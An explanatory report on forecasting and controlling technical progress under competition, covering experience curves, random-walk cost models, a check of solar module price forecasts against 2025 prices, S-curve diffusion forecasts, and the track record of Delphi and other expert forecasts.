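# Predicting and Controlling Technical Progress Under Competition

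## What does it mean to predict or control technical progress?

Technical progress means new or better products and methods. Much of it comes from research and development (R&D), the organised work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products or methods that work. People try to predict technical progress because their plans depend on it. An electricity company choosing what to build wants to know what solar panels will cost in fifteen years, and an air force wants to know what aircraft its opponents will be flying. People also try to control technical progress by planning projects, choosing which research to fund and sometimes trying to hold back a technology they consider dangerous.

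Competition makes technical progress harder to predict and control. When several companies or countries work towards the same result, each one's plans depend on what the others do, and none of them alone decides when the technology arrives. This has long been a problem in energy, computer chips, weapons, drugs and biology, and it is now one in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

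### Rate and direction

The rate of progress is how fast a stated measure of cost or performance improves, usually in percent a year. Rates differ greatly between technologies, even those that serve the same purpose. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three technologies related to electricity generation. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled since the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The price of solar modules, the panels themselves, has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

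The forecaster's choice of measure matters. Solar modules have fallen in price faster than the other equipment an installation needs, so a forecast for modules would be too optimistic if applied to whole installations.

The direction of progress is which problems people work on and which kinds of solution they develop. Nelson (1962), in his *Introduction* to *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, reported that an industry's share of all patents tended to rise and then fall as inventors moved on to other industries, and that over the long run inventors had moved from crafts and simple mechanics towards physics and chemistry. Direction also includes the details of what a single company works on. When demand for communications grew, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, were running short of radio frequencies, so they designed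 equipment for frequencies that nobody had used before. An outsider who knew that demand was growing could have predicted that Bell would spend more on research, but Nelson pointed out that predicting the subject of that research required knowing the industry well enough to think of frequencies as a scarce resource.

### What a forecast can be about

*Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (US National Academies, 2009) defines technology forecasting to include predicting whether and when someone will invent a useful machine, material or process, what it will be like, how well it will perform and how quickly it will spread. Some of these are harder to predict than others, and success in predicting one is weak evidence of success in predicting another.

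Forecasts of a measure, such as the cost of solar capacity per watt, are the easiest to study because the technology already exists and there are past figures to work from. A forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which improvements will bring the cost down. Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's costs from its past costs, without using any information about the engineering behind it.

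A forecaster predicting an event, such as the first working device of a new kind, has no earlier figures for the event itself and has to rely on related trends, on what physics allows or on expert judgement. The forecast can be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens if it has not happened yet. If a device that does not yet exist has a 10% chance of appearing each year, there is about a 65% chance that someone will build it within ten years. Such forecasts are difficult to check because the event happens only once, and a forecast that gives it a 65% chance also allows a 35% chance that it does not occur.

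The content of a discovery is the hardest thing to forecast. Anyone who could fully describe a new working principle would already have discovered it, so a forecast of content can only be partial. For example, the inventors of the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier invented at Bell Laboratories, were looking for an amplifier made of solid material, among other things. Nelson found that they had good reasons to expect such a device to be useful. A well-informed observer could therefore have predicted their goal, but the researchers still had to discover the physical effect that made the transistor work.

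### Point forecasts, distributional forecasts and hindcasts

A forecast can be a single number, called a point forecast, or a set of probabilities for a range of outcomes, called a distributional forecast. Farmer and Lafond argue that planners need the probabilities, and that a point forecast can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the number too seriously. They cite the cost of American nuclear power, which forecasters underestimated by a factor of about three for several decades. Their own forecast for solar modules, made from prices up to 2013, gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

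A forecast's range can be very wide. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much electricity solar power will supply in 2050. The median is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, close to all the useful energy people consume today. The 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 trillion, a factor of about sixteen.

To attach realistic probabilities to a forecast, researchers need to know how wrong similar forecasts have been. Waiting twenty years to find out is rarely practical, so they use a hindcast, which means applying a forecasting method to past data as if the later years were unknown. In an invented example, a product cost $100 in 2000 and $59 in 2005, an average fall of 10% a year. Using only the data up to 2005, an analyst assumes that the cost will keep falling at that rate and forecasts $43 for 2008. The actual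 cost in 2008 was $50, so the forecast was 14% too low. The analyst then uses the costs from 2001 to 2006 to forecast 2009, and keeps moving forward a year at a time until the data run out.

One product yields only a few forecast errors, and they cover overlapping periods. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled errors from 53 technologies, after adjusting for the fact that some costs fluctuate more than others. Suppose the actual cost three years ahead in such a pool was between 0.7 and 1.4 times the forecast in nine cases out of ten. An analyst who now forecasts a cost of $20 in three years can give a 90% range of $14 to $28. This range assumes the new technology will behave like the old ones, which is the assumption a sceptic should question.

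A hindcast is also a less strict test if it uses information that a real forecaster would not have had. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a method that predicts a product's cost from the total amount that manufacturers have made. Their hindcasts used the true production figures for the years being forecast. They say so plainly, and this is common practice, but it makes the results conditional forecasts of how much costs will fall if production grows by a given amount.

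Conditional forecasts connect prediction with control. A government that wants cheaper solar panels would like to know what will happen if it pays for more of them. A trend over time doesn't show this, but a relation between production and cost does, provided that higher production causes the lower cost. The cause may partly run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. A government could therefore misjudge the effect of its purchases by relying on a relation that is good enough for predicting costs. Lafond and colleagues set this reverse causation aside to develop their method.

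### Three senses of control

"Controlling technology" can mean at least three things, and different people are in a position to do them.

A company or a government office can try to deliver its own project on time, within budget and with the promised performance. The managers who hire the staff and set the targets are the people who can do this. They have considerable power over the project but often know too little to predict how it will turn out. Studies of American weapons projects in the 1950s found that planners were poor at predicting cost, performance and development time.

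Steering a whole field means influencing what many separate groups work on. Most of this influence comes from funders and large buyers, such as research agencies, foundations, defence ministries and big corporations. Around 1960, according to Nelson, the US federal government accounted for more than half of the country's demand for R&D, which gave it great influence over the direction of research, though it did not simply dictate what people worked on. In academic science, the choice of problems depended partly on what individual scientists found interesting and partly on the judgement of senior colleagues who controlled resources and rewards.

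The remaining sense is slowing or stopping a technology that others also pursue. Any competitor can practise restraint by developing a technology more slowly than it could, or not at all. But a company that cancels its own project doesn't stop the technology if a rival carries on, and it may lose the market to that rival. To slow the technology itself, competitors usually need a common rule that binds them all. A government can impose one on the companies in its territory. No authority can do the same between countries, so governments have to agree on the rule and find a way to check that the others keep it. A country that controls an essential material or machine can also refuse to sell it.

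Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. A project can meet every target and still be worthless because a competitor finished first. A funder can move hundreds of laboratories to a new problem without being able to predict when any of them will solve it.

### Hidden rivals and unplanned results

A competitor's best move depends on what its rivals are doing, which it can see only in part. This difficulty is clearest in an R&D race, where rivals pursue the same result and the first to reach it gains most of the reward. The rival ahead is called the leader, and the one behind is called the follower.

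Suppose a laboratory's budget gives it a constant hazard rate of success of 10% a year. With no competitors, it will wait ten years for success on average. If it has one equally good rival, its chance of being first is one in two, and the average wait until one of them succeeds drops to five years. If the rival's hazard rate is three times as high, the laboratory's chance of being first drops to one in four and the average wait to two and a half years. The laboratory might respond to this stronger rival by spending more or by switching to another project. The laboratory and its rival each have to decide what to do without seeing the other's budget or unpublished results.

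Outside forecasters are no better able to predict progress. In this example, the expected time to the first success varies by a factor of four, depending on a competitor they may not know about. Their forecast can also change the outcome if a laboratory reads it and speeds up. This helps explain why organisations use technology forecasting to estimate what a competitor will be able to do, as well as what is technically possible.

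The other difficulty is that some decisive results come from work aimed elsewhere. One of the studies Nelson introduced found that only a small proportion of the chemical company Du Pont's major new products and processes began as its own inventions. Nylon, neoprene and Dacron were important exceptions, but many of the others came from other large laboratories. Someone who had studied only Du Pont's research programme would have missed most of these inventions.

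How much new science redirects engineering seems to depend on the industry. At Bell Laboratories, researchers looked for problems that new scientific knowledge could solve, so an advance in physics could change the direction of engineering. The economist Jacob Schmookler found little of this in the four industries he studied, where inventors began with a practical problem and used science more as a reference book. Nelson suspected that communications was closer to basic science than railways or papermaking, but admitted that nobody could say exactly what "closer" meant.

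Unplanned results also make technical progress harder to control. A funder who concentrates money on one goal may take it away from work that would have produced a result the goal depends on. Governments that agree to ban a technology may fail to restrict related research that later makes the technology easy to build.

### Where the question came from

The earliest work cited in Lafond's review of the field, *Forecasting Technological Progress*, is "The Prediction of Inventions" (1937), by the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan. In the same year a US government committee released *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report directed by another sociologist, William Ogburn, in the hope that a government able to foresee inventions could plan for them. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article of the time, imagined how different the country might have been if officials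 in 1900 had foreseen the car, the aeroplane and the radio. The report picked out thirteen inventions that might soon come into wide use, including television, air conditioning, the mechanical cotton picker and crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution (Science News, *From the July 31, 1937, issue*). Several of these already existed, so the committee was largely forecasting how they would spread.

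After that the military took the lead. In September 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked the aeronautical scientist Theodore von Kármán to look decades ahead. Von Kármán and 33 academic colleagues spent a year studying wartime research in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), the Air Force's own history of its forecasts. Their report, *Toward New Horizons* (1945), treated the intercontinental missile as feasible when other scientists had dismissed it, according to a memorial article on von Kármán in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *Toward New Horizons*. The Air Force adopted both of the report's main recommendations, constant scientific advice and a separate organisation for R&D, and commissioned a new forecast about every ten years. Yet according to the foreword to Gorn's history, by the 1980s no institution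 had taken charge of forecasting and directing "the pace and direction of technological change", even within the Air Force.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation created in the late 1940s to advise the Air Force, worked on both predicting and controlling technical progress. Its staff developed the Delphi method for questioning panels of experts, and its economists studied how weapons projects turned out. One of those economists, Charles Hitch, began the initiative that led to a conference on invention at the University of Minnesota in 1960. Nelson, who was also at RAND, edited the papers as *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* (1962). Part of the motive was the arms race with the Soviet Union, and part was a puzzle about economic growth. Extra machinery and other capital explained only a small fraction of the rise in American output per worker, and technical change seemed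 to be an important part of the rest. Rosenberg and Stern (2012), in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, credit the book with making invention something that economists try to explain, whereas earlier growth models had taken it as given. They also trace the theory of patent races to Kenneth Arrow's chapter in the book.

The writers Nelson surveyed disagreed about whether technical progress could be predicted. Those who saw invention as problem solving, full of surprises, doubted that a predictive theory was possible. Others looked at the economic and social forces that determine which problems people take up, and believed that general tendencies were predictable even if specific inventions were not. Neither side had a systematic test. Long cost records for dozens of technologies now make it possible to test at least one general tendency, the rate at which a technology gets cheaper.

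## How well do past rates of improvement predict future ones?

Most statistical forecasts of a technology's cost use one of two simple rules. The older one is Wright's law, or the experience curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage every time the total number built doubled. The formula is

cost = a·x^(−b)

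where x is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar modules Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.38, which means that each doubling cuts the price by 23%.

The other rule is the generalised Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and the chip industry later planned around his prediction. In the general version, the cost of any technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

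cost = B·e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline, which differs from one technology to another.

Only Wright's law suggests that a buyer could make costs fall faster by ordering more, and this would work only if production causes costs to fall.

### Why the two laws give nearly the same forecasts

In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law become identical when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production follows x = A·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives cost = B·(x/A)^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g. Solar modules fit this closely. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the direct estimate of b.

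In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual records. The rules were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law that leaves out the latest year's production, a rule in which cost depends only on the current year's output, and two combinations of these. They ran hindcasts with all six and dropped the combination of Moore's and Wright's laws because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. They then compared the other five using 37,745 hindcast errors.

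Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. For all five rules, the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, started at around 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. This means a typical cost forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The rule that used only current output did worse at short range, so accumulated experience seems to matter as well as factory size. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

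Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. Wright's law came out only slightly ahead, even with the true production figures, and they found that the laws nearly tie because cumulative production is very smooth. One year's output is a small addition to everything made before, so booms and slumps hardly show. If production grows at a rate g and its yearly growth has variance s², the growth of cumulative production has a variance of roughly s²·tanh(g/2). With g at 10% a year, about a twentieth of the variance remains, so cumulative production is hard to distinguish from a steady time trend.

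Researchers need technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to tell Wright's law and Moore's law apart, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them. Other evidence is scattered and mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved greatly before anyone had produced much of them, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's law. But Moore's law does not fit well with the observation by Nagy and colleagues that information technology has improved at an increasing rate over long periods.

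Wright's law is also hard to apply because records rarely start with the first unit, so the analyst has to guess how much producers had already made. Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier production had grown at the same rate as in the recorded years. American milk output grew by less than 1% a year, which implies more than a century's worth of earlier output. Cumulative production therefore rises very slowly, and under Wright's law that rise has to account for the whole 2% annual improvement in dairy farming. The resulting learning rate of 83% per doubling is too unreliable to use for planning.

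### Treating cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond used the simpler rule, in which cost depends only on time, and asked how wrong its forecasts ought to be. They worked with the logarithm of cost, because equal percentage changes then become equal steps. Their basic model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly step and n is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and the typical size of the shocks is called K. For solar modules the drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15. With those values, the price should rise in about one year in four even though the trend is downwards.

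In the random walk model, shocks are permanent, so if a shortage pushes up the price, the forecast starts from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a line through all the past data and assumed that the price would return to it. Solar had become more expensive just before their forecast began, so their forecast drops suddenly in its first year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

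To make a forecast, the analyst takes the change in log cost over the last m years and divides it by m. This is the estimated drift. The analyst multiplies it by τ, the number of years ahead, and adds the result to the latest log cost. The forecast will be wrong by some amount, which Farmer and Lafond measured in multiples of the technology's own K. The expected square of this normalised error is

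(m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent one, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so this part of the squared error grows in proportion to time.

The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error is added for every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. With only five yearly changes, the second term equals the first at five years ahead and is four times as large at twenty. With 33 yearly changes, it is still smaller than the first at twenty years.

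The factor (m−1)/(m−3) arises because the analyst must also estimate K. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but raises it by only 7% when m is 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated each drift from five yearly changes, which gave them 8,212 possible forecasts, and concentrated on the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. Five changes are too few for a good forecast, but the short window let them run many tests. When they lengthened it to as many as 16 changes, the errors shrank about as much as the theory predicted. This suggests that the trends were stable enough for older data to remain useful.

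The errors also grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good or bad year to be followed by another like it. They added a parameter, θ, for its strength and found that 0.63 matched the errors well. This part of the method is less secure because they fitted θ to the same errors they were trying to explain. Direct estimates from the individual technologies average about 0.25, a value that their tests rejected. The correction may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

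Farmer and Lafond also found that the future prices of faster-improving technologies are less certain. Across the 53 technologies, the noise, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology improving at 5% a year would typically have a K of about 0.06, and one improving at 50% a year a K of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Although a faster-improving technology's future price is harder to predict, the technology is more likely to get cheaper, because the noise grows a little less than in proportion to the rate of improvement.

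### The solar forecast for 2025

Forecasts for solar modules can now be tested, because enough time has passed since the data ended. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in cost. The median forecast for 2025, twelve years ahead, is 0.82·e^(−0.10×12), or about $0.25 in 2013 dollars.

In the simple model, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.15·√(12 + 144/33), or 0.61. A 95% range extends about 2.04 times this far in each direction. (The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in K.) Dividing and multiplying the median by the resulting factor of 3.4 gives a range of about $0.07 to $0.85. Correcting for autocorrelation raises the typical error to 0.82 and widens the range to about $0.05 to $1.30, but doesn't change the median.

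*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives average prices for several types of module sold in Europe. *Jenny Chase 2025 “opinions about solar” thread* (Chase, 2025) puts the price of modules at 8.9 US cents per watt, and higher in the United States and India because of trade barriers. Overall American prices, measured by the GDP deflator, rose by about 36% between 2013 and 2025, so the table divides the 2025 prices by 1.36.

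| Modules | Source | Price per watt, 2025 dollars | Price per watt, 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifacial (collect light on both sides) | Dardour and colleagues | $0.27 | $0.20 |
| High-efficiency | Dardour and colleagues | $0.15 | $0.11 |
| General price, October 2025 | Chase | $0.089 | $0.07 |

All three prices are below the median forecast. Bifacial modules, which had about two-thirds of the market, came closest. High-efficiency modules cost less than half the median but were well within the range. Chase's figure, 6.5 cents before rounding, is just below the simple model's lower limit but within the corrected model's range. The median forecast was 1.2 to 3.8 times the actual price, depending on the module. A 2013 forecast of no change in price would have been off by a factor of 4 to 12.

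One outcome cannot show whether the range had the right width, and the comparison is rough. No single source covers the whole period on the same basis. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) joins three, with Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 and European benchmark prices from 2010. The 2025 prices were also unusually low relative to production costs. Manufacturers had built too many factories, and according to Dardour and colleagues, Chinese companies often sold modules close to or below cost. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from a price war. A trend forecast can't separate price cuts caused by a price war from those caused by technical progress, and it treats competition between manufacturers as part of the noise.

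Farmer and Lafond also used the model to estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and was not improving. They estimated a 50% chance that solar would be cheaper by 2024, about eleven years later. If the competitor's cost is less predictable, the probability rises more slowly but still reaches 50% in the same year. By 2025, all the modules in the table cost less than the hypothetical competitor's $0.27.

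Modules are only part of the cost of a solar system. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) made up about 35% of the cost of building a large solar plant. The cost of building a plant fell by 12% in China in 2025 and rose by 9% in the United States, where import tariffs were higher. For rooftop systems, Chase puts the cost of everything except the module at $0.50 to $3.00 per watt, so these systems would not be cheap even if modules were free. In a review of a decade of work on these models, Lafond lists a country-by-country study of renewable costs as still in progress.

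A forecast of the cost of solar electricity, rather than of modules alone, has a less consistent record. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They estimated that electricity from large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents. According to Dardour and colleagues, large plants completed in 2020 produced electricity at about 6 cents in 2025 dollars, or a little over 4 cents in 2010 dollars. The forecast was therefore very close. But the global average cost has hardly changed since 2023, and the forecast for household panels in 2030 is 2 cents. The range around that forecast, 0.4 to 11 cents, is so wide that almost any outcome would fall within it.

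### What the tests leave out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines, gas-fired power stations and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of technologies that improve, but the choice relied on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone comparing solar and nuclear power in the 1960s could not have known which of them belonged in the sample. A forecast range based on errors for technologies that improved therefore understates the risk that a new one will not.

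The remaining sample also has limited variety. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of those records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop before the oil shocks that made chemical production more expensive. Long records also count for much more than short ones, because the number of possible hindcasts grows with roughly the square of a record's length. The 79-year record for American milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule. The overall pattern held when they gave each technology equal weight, and when they repeatedly removed half the technologies at random. But reweighting cannot correct for technologies missing from the database, and researchers collected most of this data because someone had already published a cost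 curve.

Price records can also miss improvements in quality. A kilowatt-hour is the same in any decade, though power stations have had to become cleaner and safer, which raised their costs. But a television set is not the same product it was in 1950, and if its quality rises while its price stays level, the record shows no progress. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws mostly add noise, so better data would produce better forecasts. That is plausible for random errors, but less so when a product's makers switch from cutting the price to improving the quality, because the measured trend would then change even if the speed of progress did not.

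Trends sometimes break. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which is one reason the 2025 range is so wide. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their hindcasts ran through several, so the errors they measured include the effects of breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, they found signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted, but they had few records long enough to check this, and solar modules improved faster than predicted.

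### Forecasting how far a technology will spread

A forecast with Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, and extrapolating exponential growth only works for so long. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while the world's total energy use had been growing by 2.6%. If both rates continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. By the same arithmetic, solar would supply all of it about five years later. Growth has to slow at some point, and the usual way to describe this is an S-curve, in which use of a technology grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling.

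The ceiling is the hardest part of an S-curve to estimate, because the early stretch of the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth and so contains little information about where growth will end. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) shows that standard fitting methods also tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. This helps explain why energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated technologies such as solar power.

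Wagenvoort's remedy relies on early data giving fairly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and the noise. He uses those estimates to simulate many artificial technologies with known ceilings, fits curves to their early years and measures how far the fitted ceilings are from the true ones. He then uses that error to correct the ceiling estimated from the real data. For solar power and electric vehicles, the corrected curves point to continued growth.

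The thesis also compares the growth histories of 120 technologies over several centuries. Their growth curves are asymmetric, with a slowdown that does not mirror the take-off. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, with its shape parameter fixed at about two-thirds, explains nearly 95% of the variation. Because the shape is so similar across technologies, a forecaster can take it from completed histories and combine it with a new technology's short record. In hindcasts, outcomes fell within the forecast ranges about as often as the stated probabilities implied.

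The thesis's median forecast for solar power in 2050 is close to that of the working paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues, but its 90% range is even wider, from 13 to 470 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. The top of the range is about 60% higher than the paper's, so modelling choices alone make a large difference. The same method forecasts much less wind power. Its median of about 5 trillion kilowatt-hours, with a range of 4 to 17 trillion, is below what many climate scenarios assume.

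As with the cost data, the sample consists of technologies that succeeded. Wagenvoort kept only histories that cover a complete S-curve and removed the years when a technology was dying out. He examined nuclear energy separately, as a case of disruption from outside. Anyone using the method on a young technology therefore assumes that no such disruption will interrupt its growth.

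## Can experts foresee what will be invented, and when?

Forecasters can extend a cost trend only for a technology that already exists. To estimate when something new will appear, they have mostly asked experts. Several researchers have counted how many old predictions with specific dates came true. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

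### The Delphi method

The best-known way of questioning experts is the Delphi method, developed at RAND. The experts, who never meet, answer questionnaires, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The method is meant to let them consider each other's arguments without being swayed by a forceful speaker or a famous name.

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart.

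In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced these to 49 items. In the second round, each member estimated the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each member gave the item an even chance of arriving. The median of those years became the panel's forecast, and the quartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, measured how much the panel disagreed. In the third round, members saw the group's view on the disputed items, and those who differed from it gave their reasons. In the fourth, they saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons and answered again.

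The median forecast for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. For the chemical correction of hereditary defects, the median moved only from 1993 to 2000, but the quartile range shrank from 51 years to 20. Across all the repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths of the original.

This shows that the panels came to agree, but not that they became more accurate. Some of the agreement came from clearer wording. The automation panel's range for a machine that could score above 150 on IQ tests narrowed from 40 years to 16 after the researchers explained what "comprehends" meant in the question. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that seeing the group's answers put mild social pressure on panelists.

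RAND researchers disagreed about the value of the Delphi method. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments in which the procedure made group estimates more accurate, but the questions were general-knowledge ones whose answers the researchers could look up. A later RAND analysis argued that Delphi's experts often did no better than laymen and that its organisers could manufacture a consensus.

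The 1964 panels did not claim much precision. The middle half of a panel's answers spanned, on average, about as many years as the panel expected to pass before the event. For an event expected in 36 years, the middle half typically ran from 24 to 60 years ahead. Panel members also gave the years by which they thought an event had a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened, and the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year.

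### What happened by 2000

The panels' combined forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. None of this happened on time. The median date for fusion power was 1986, with a quartile range of 1980 to 2000, so even the late end of the range was too early. But in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an informal look back published by RAND, Bauman (2020) credits the panels with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation.

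A more famous list appeared three years later in *The Year 2000*, by the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "good", and about 45% met that standard.

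Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communications were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. The best-rated items included the pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which the forecasters could extend.

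Albright's panel graded even the vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and disagreed most about those. But the overall result doesn't seem to depend on who was grading. The futurist Andy Hines wondered why this success rate was so much lower than others he had seen, so he graded the list himself. He found that 49% of the items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

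Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. To judge whether they meant this literally, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, looked at their second list, of "less likely" innovations. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Anything on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%. If they did mean it literally, they were badly overconfident, although they also said that their book was not an attempt to predict the future.

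Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a stricter test to both works and 14 other documents. Her team looked for published evidence that each event had happened, and when. A forecast of a single date succeeded only if it missed by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 12 of Kahn and Wiener's 32 checkable forecasts succeeded, as did 11 of Gordon and Helmer's 61.

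Vague wording was a serious problem here too. The analysts used a standard list of meanings for common vague phrases and recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. They found that 41% needed at least a moderate amount. One of the 1964 forecasts was that armies would have light rocket weapons for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned the study, gives another example from the 1964 panel, which expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet fulfilled this forecast depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

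Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guesses, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. The forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all of them from the 1964 study, succeeded 17% of the time. She concluded that every forecasting method does better than guessing, but her test showed only that expert opinion was not clearly worse. The comparison is also unfair to the experts, because Mullins assumed that every event being guessed at would happen within 59 years, while the experts' forecasts counted as failures if the event never happened. Open Philanthropy did not find the benchmark convincing either.

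### Predicting whether and predicting when

Military forecasters appear to have a much better record. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about the equipment of ground forces in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published or prepared in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, with at least four judging each forecast. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

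The judges had an easier rule to apply. A technology counted if, at any point up to 2020, any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun even experimental use. Judges could also give partial credit, and most gave half marks to a forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. They had dropped the vaguest statements at the start. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" and treated each forecast as a plain assertion, which made the test harder on the forecasters.

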